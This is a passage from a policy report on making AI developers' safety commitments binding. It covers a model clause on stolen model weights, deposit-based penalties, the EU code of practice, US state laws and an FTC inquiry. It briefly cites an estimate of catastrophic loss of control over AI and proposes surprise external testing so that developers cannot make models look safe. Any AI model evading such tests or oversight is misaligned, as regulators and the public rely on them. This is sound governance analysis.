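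These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop work that its rivals are free to continue, but not that the agreement with California was the reason. OpenAI's safety framework, which predates the memorandum, required safeguards during development for any model at the critical level. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point, and Axios also attributes the Astra slowdown to the framework. The framework is a pledge that OpenAI can rewrite, but the company appears to have followed it in this case.

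Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. Managers could therefore have ordered all three pauses without an order from the committee.

Neither OpenAI nor Kolter appears to have said publicly whether the committee ordered a pause, asked for one or merely heard about it. The Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported on 10 September that the committee had the final say on releases, including that of Astra the week before. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about Kolter's position. Astra came out, so the committee evidently did not block it in the end. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee insisted on extra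 safeguards first or asked for nothing.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), the committee's newest member, estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano was encouraged that other committee members took the problem seriously, but wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and so would probably not ask anyone to take the committee's work on trust. The memorandum lets the attorney general see the contract that defines the committee's powers, but doesn't require OpenAI to publish it or any record of the committee's decisions. The lawsuit may bring some of those records out, because the state can demand documents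 and question witnesses under oath if the case goes ahead.

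## What terms a binding safety agreement would need

California's memorandum with OpenAI names a court to settle disputes, but it sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no fine for hiding one. Facebook's first order carried penalties, but Facebook chose its own assessor. The Dutch agreements put money at stake, but the minister then halved the penalty. A drafter could write a term to address each weakness. Persuading a developer to sign the agreement would be harder, and would depend on what the government could offer or threaten.

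### Terms for the known failures

Each duty in a binding agreement needs a deadline and a specified piece of evidence. Dutch universities and AI developers both kept promises of this kind most reliably. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence sufficient to show that a company had met it. Some promises in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) meet this standard, and others don't. A company that signs must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must also take "appropriate" safety measures, which the code defines as those suitable and necessary for the purpose. An official can use the dates of the company's emails to prove that it broke the five-day rule, but experts could argue for years about which measures were appropriate.

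Duties like these provide little evidence of whether a model is dangerous. An agreement could add unannounced tests by outsiders, and if a model failed, the developer would have to hold it back until it passed a second test. Because a delay is expensive, the developer would want its model to look safe, so the testers should choose the model version, the date and the number of attempts.

The choice of evaluator matters as much as what the evaluator can see. Under the EU code, the developer appoints its own outside evaluators. If it can't find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. An evaluator counts as independent under the code if it doesn't depend financially on the company, but one that hopes for next year's contract might still qualify. In a binding agreement, the authority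 should choose the evaluator and pay it from a fund that all signatories contribute to, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

The parties also need a published list of every change. Zhu found that companies failed to spell out about two-thirds of their changes, and notes that existing rules don't require such a list. The EU code requires a changelog describing "how and why" a framework changed, and California gives developers 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification. Unannounced changes made up 60% of the total in three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign that it helped. Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change and its direction. An agreement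 could go further and make any unlisted change void. A developer that quietly dropped a duty would still be bound by it, and so would have a reason to keep the list complete.

An official who has to start a penalty can avoid trouble by doing nothing. The agreement should therefore impose the sanction automatically unless someone acts to lift it. The developer could deposit money when it signs and get it back only when the checker certifies that the developer kept its promises. The Dutch found it easier to withhold approval than to punish a poor result, which supports this design. However, the developer would then pressure the checker instead.

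Finally, the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a missed target and what happens after one. British ministers counted targets that departments had "partly met", and European car makers listed possible excuses beforehand. The agreement should set the penalty for each day or point missed, list the only valid excuses and name the person who judges them. A developer that needs more time should have to ask for it publicly before the deadline. Paying the penalty should not end the developer's duty to meet the target.

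### A model clause on stolen weights

Model weights are a good subject for a first clause because an inspector can check how a company stores them, and because companies did worst on their promise to the White House about weights. The clause below borrows its register and five-day limit from the EU code, and its other terms are new.

1. The developer keeps a register of every place where it stores the weights of its most capable models, released or not, and a log of every copy.
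2. If the developer learns or has good reason to suspect that weights have left those places without permission, it tells the authority and the inspector within five days.
3. The authority chooses the inspector and pays it from a fund to which every signatory contributes. The inspector may read the records, interview staff and try to break in, all without notice.
4. Each year the developer deposits 7% of its latest quarterly revenue. The authority returns the deposit, less any losses under paragraph 5, if the inspector certifies that the records are complete. Otherwise the authority keeps it.
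5. A late report costs 1% of the deposit a day, up to 20%. Hiding an incident costs the whole deposit. Reporting one on time costs nothing.
6. The authority may waive a loss only by publishing its reasons. The developer may appeal to a named court.
7. Only both parties together may change this clause. They publish each change, its direction and the reason 30 days before it takes effect. An unlisted change has no effect.

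The clause binds both the developer that signs it and the authority, which must return the money when the developer has earned it. An inspector whom the developer neither hires nor pays directly checks whether the records are complete and how many days a report took. A developer that fails loses up to 7% of a quarter's revenue, and neither side can change the terms alone or in private.

Paragraph 5 protects a company that looks hard for thefts, since it loses nothing by finding one if it reports it. (The EU code similarly says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.) The certificate is the weak point, because a slow or hostile inspector could cost an innocent company a great deal of money. The full agreement would therefore need a deadline for the inspector too.

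The clause also doesn't specify how good the security must be, so a developer with poor security and accurate records would comply. The EU code suggests a standard that could fill this gap. Signatories must protect their models against a range of attackers, including those roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. An authority could hire such a team, give it that budget and see whether it gets the weights.

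### How large the sanction has to be

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's new AI law, about every eight minutes. The clause's 7%, the share of the teaching grant that the Dutch put at stake, would be about $1.2 billion of that quarter's revenue.

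The right size for a fine depends on what the company gains by breaking its word. Suppose reporting a problem would delay a new model by two weeks and cost the company 5% of its revenue over those two weeks. At Anthropic's revenue rate, that is about $129 million. If the company sees a one in four chance that officials will find out and punish it, the fine has to exceed $517 million for honesty to be cheaper. At one in ten, it has to exceed $1.29 billion, slightly more than the whole deposit. A $1 million fine would not be enough even if discovery were certain. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the fine needed, so the authority can set a smaller fine if it spends more on inspectors.

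The gap between the penalties for lateness and concealment also matters. For Anthropic, a late report would cost about $12 million a day, up to $238 million, while hiding the theft would put $1.19 billion at risk. Hiding therefore carries the higher expected penalty if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Below that, a company already three weeks late would do better to keep quiet. The inspector's right to interview staff is meant to keep the chance of discovery above 20%, and legal protection for whistleblowers would help.

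A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, unlike a fixed fine. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and 7% of that would have been $98 million.

But a large sanction is harder to use. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and losing the deposit would have roughly tripled it. The Dutch minister was lenient over far smaller sums, so it is hard to be confident that an official would take $1.2 billion from a company that so many investors and agencies rely on. The daily losses may do more to enforce the agreement, because they start small and apply automatically.

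### What a government can offer or withhold

A developer that doesn't depend on grants will want something in return for a deposit of this size. Governments have five things to bargain with.

| Bargaining tool | What the government would do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Buy only from developers that sign | Agencies may need the excluded model |
| Market access | Bar a developer's models from sale | Local businesses lose the models too |
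| Licences | Require approval to train or release | Needs a new law |
| Lighter procedures | Ask signatories for less paperwork | Worth little if the normal rules are light |
| Liability protection | Limit some lawsuits against signatories | Victims lose a possible claim |

Their value depends on the company's sales. If government contracts brought in 2% of Anthropic's revenue, losing them would cost $340 million a quarter. If customers in the European Union brought in 15%, losing that market would cost about $2.6 billion, more than twice the deposit. (Both percentages are invented.)

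The regulator's bargaining power also has to last as long as the agreement. California could block OpenAI's restructuring only once, whereas governments renew contracts regularly and developers release new models several times a year. A clause could bar agencies from renewing contracts with a developer that has lost its deposit, which would make the loss of business automatic as well.

A government can also end up rewarding companies for meeting targets that are too easy, as Britain did with its energy tax discount for factories. A government offering developers protection from lawsuits should therefore agree the safety standard before the protection, and withdraw the protection from any developer that stops meeting the standard.

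### Europe's code and the law behind it

The European Union already combines a negotiated code of practice with binding law. Its AI Act imposes duties on every company that sells general-purpose AI models there, with extra duties for the most capable models. Following the code is one way to show compliance. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

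Companies that sign the code face lighter procedures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but the AI Act still applies to it.

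This was enough to attract most of the large developers. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro quotes its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter set a minimum standard far above current industry practice.

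Developers can still release a model without asking permission, but they must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model's risks by the day it goes on sale. If the office thinks they are acting in good faith, they may send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

The backstop has carried penalties since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, but the maximum would be far smaller if officials based the fine on an earlier year. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block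 market access*).

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the riskiest models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

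*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow these questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

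Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). An agreement could settle some of that doubt in advance by naming what it covers. The model clause names unreleased models, which were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

### American laws and the FTC

Three American states have passed laws that an agreement could build on. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives details of the Illinois law.

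| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | For developers with revenue above $500 million a year: publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |

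These laws bind even developers who refuse to sign an agreement, which an agreement can't do. An agreement could add what the laws lack: a complete list of changes, an inspector chosen by the authority and a sanction larger than eight minutes' revenue. It shouldn't loosen what the law already requires. If a theft of weights counted as a critical incident in New York, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, so the model clause would need to specify that the shortest deadline applies.

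Illinois may be the best place to start, because large developers there will need annual audits from 2028 anyway. A developer might accept an auditor chosen by the state if the same audit also satisfied its customers, its insurers and other governments.

The FTC, which negotiated both Facebook orders, offers another route to a binding agreement. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (Axios, 2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

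The FTC's inquiry relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can't enforce a voluntary safety commitment directly, but a company that advertises a commitment and knowingly breaks it may have deceived its customers. If the inquiry finds a violation, the FTC could write something like the model clause into a settlement, and the company would then face penalties for breaking it. Anthropic is taking the threat seriously and has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But President Trump has promised not to limit the development of AI, and a lenient settlement would leave developers with duties as vague as those in Facebook's 2012 order.

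### Objections

Critics of strict terms say that a developer would move its work to the state or country with the weakest rules. That is a serious problem for rules that depend on where a company trains its models, but less so for rules about sales, since a company that leaves California still wants European customers. Competition with China is a reason to be reluctant to slow down, but it doesn't justify poor security for model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the model without having to develop it. Requiring a developer to halt a training run is harder to defend given that competition, but rivals have sometimes accepted checks on each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

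Congress could also override (pre-empt) the state laws, though not European law, with a weaker national one. Companies facing three sets of rules have good reason to want that. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so a very weak law looks less likely than it did. An agreement could state that its duties continue even if the statute behind them no longer applies, although a court might treat a state agreement as regulation and find it pre-empted too. California's memorandum is probably safer than most, because it rests on the state's supervision of charities rather than on any AI law.

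The hardest objection to answer is that regulators depend on the companies they regulate. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its powers, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office does have some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a new scientific adviser and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

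Access to raw test transcripts would help regulators more than extra reports. Under the EU code, a developer must supply at least five random samples of what its model did in each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. If 2% of a model's answers were dangerous, five samples would have about a 10% chance of including one, while 100 samples would have an 87% chance. One person can read 100 transcripts in a few days, but judging whether the test was well designed takes an expert whom developers would also like to hire, which is a reason to pay inspectors well from the pooled fund.

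The last objection comes from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. Several companies promising one another to delay their models could look like a cartel. Most of the terms above avoid this problem because each developer signs separately with the authority and promises to keep records and report thefts, which doesn't restrict its sales. The difficult case is Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal to give outsiders the power to halt work, which would take effect once enough companies have signed. Congress could exempt such an arrangement. A state might also be able to protect it, since American courts allow a state to shield private restrictions on competition if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises it. Senator Hawley has objected to exempting AI companies, but a narrower exemption could cover only the halts that an independent body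 orders.
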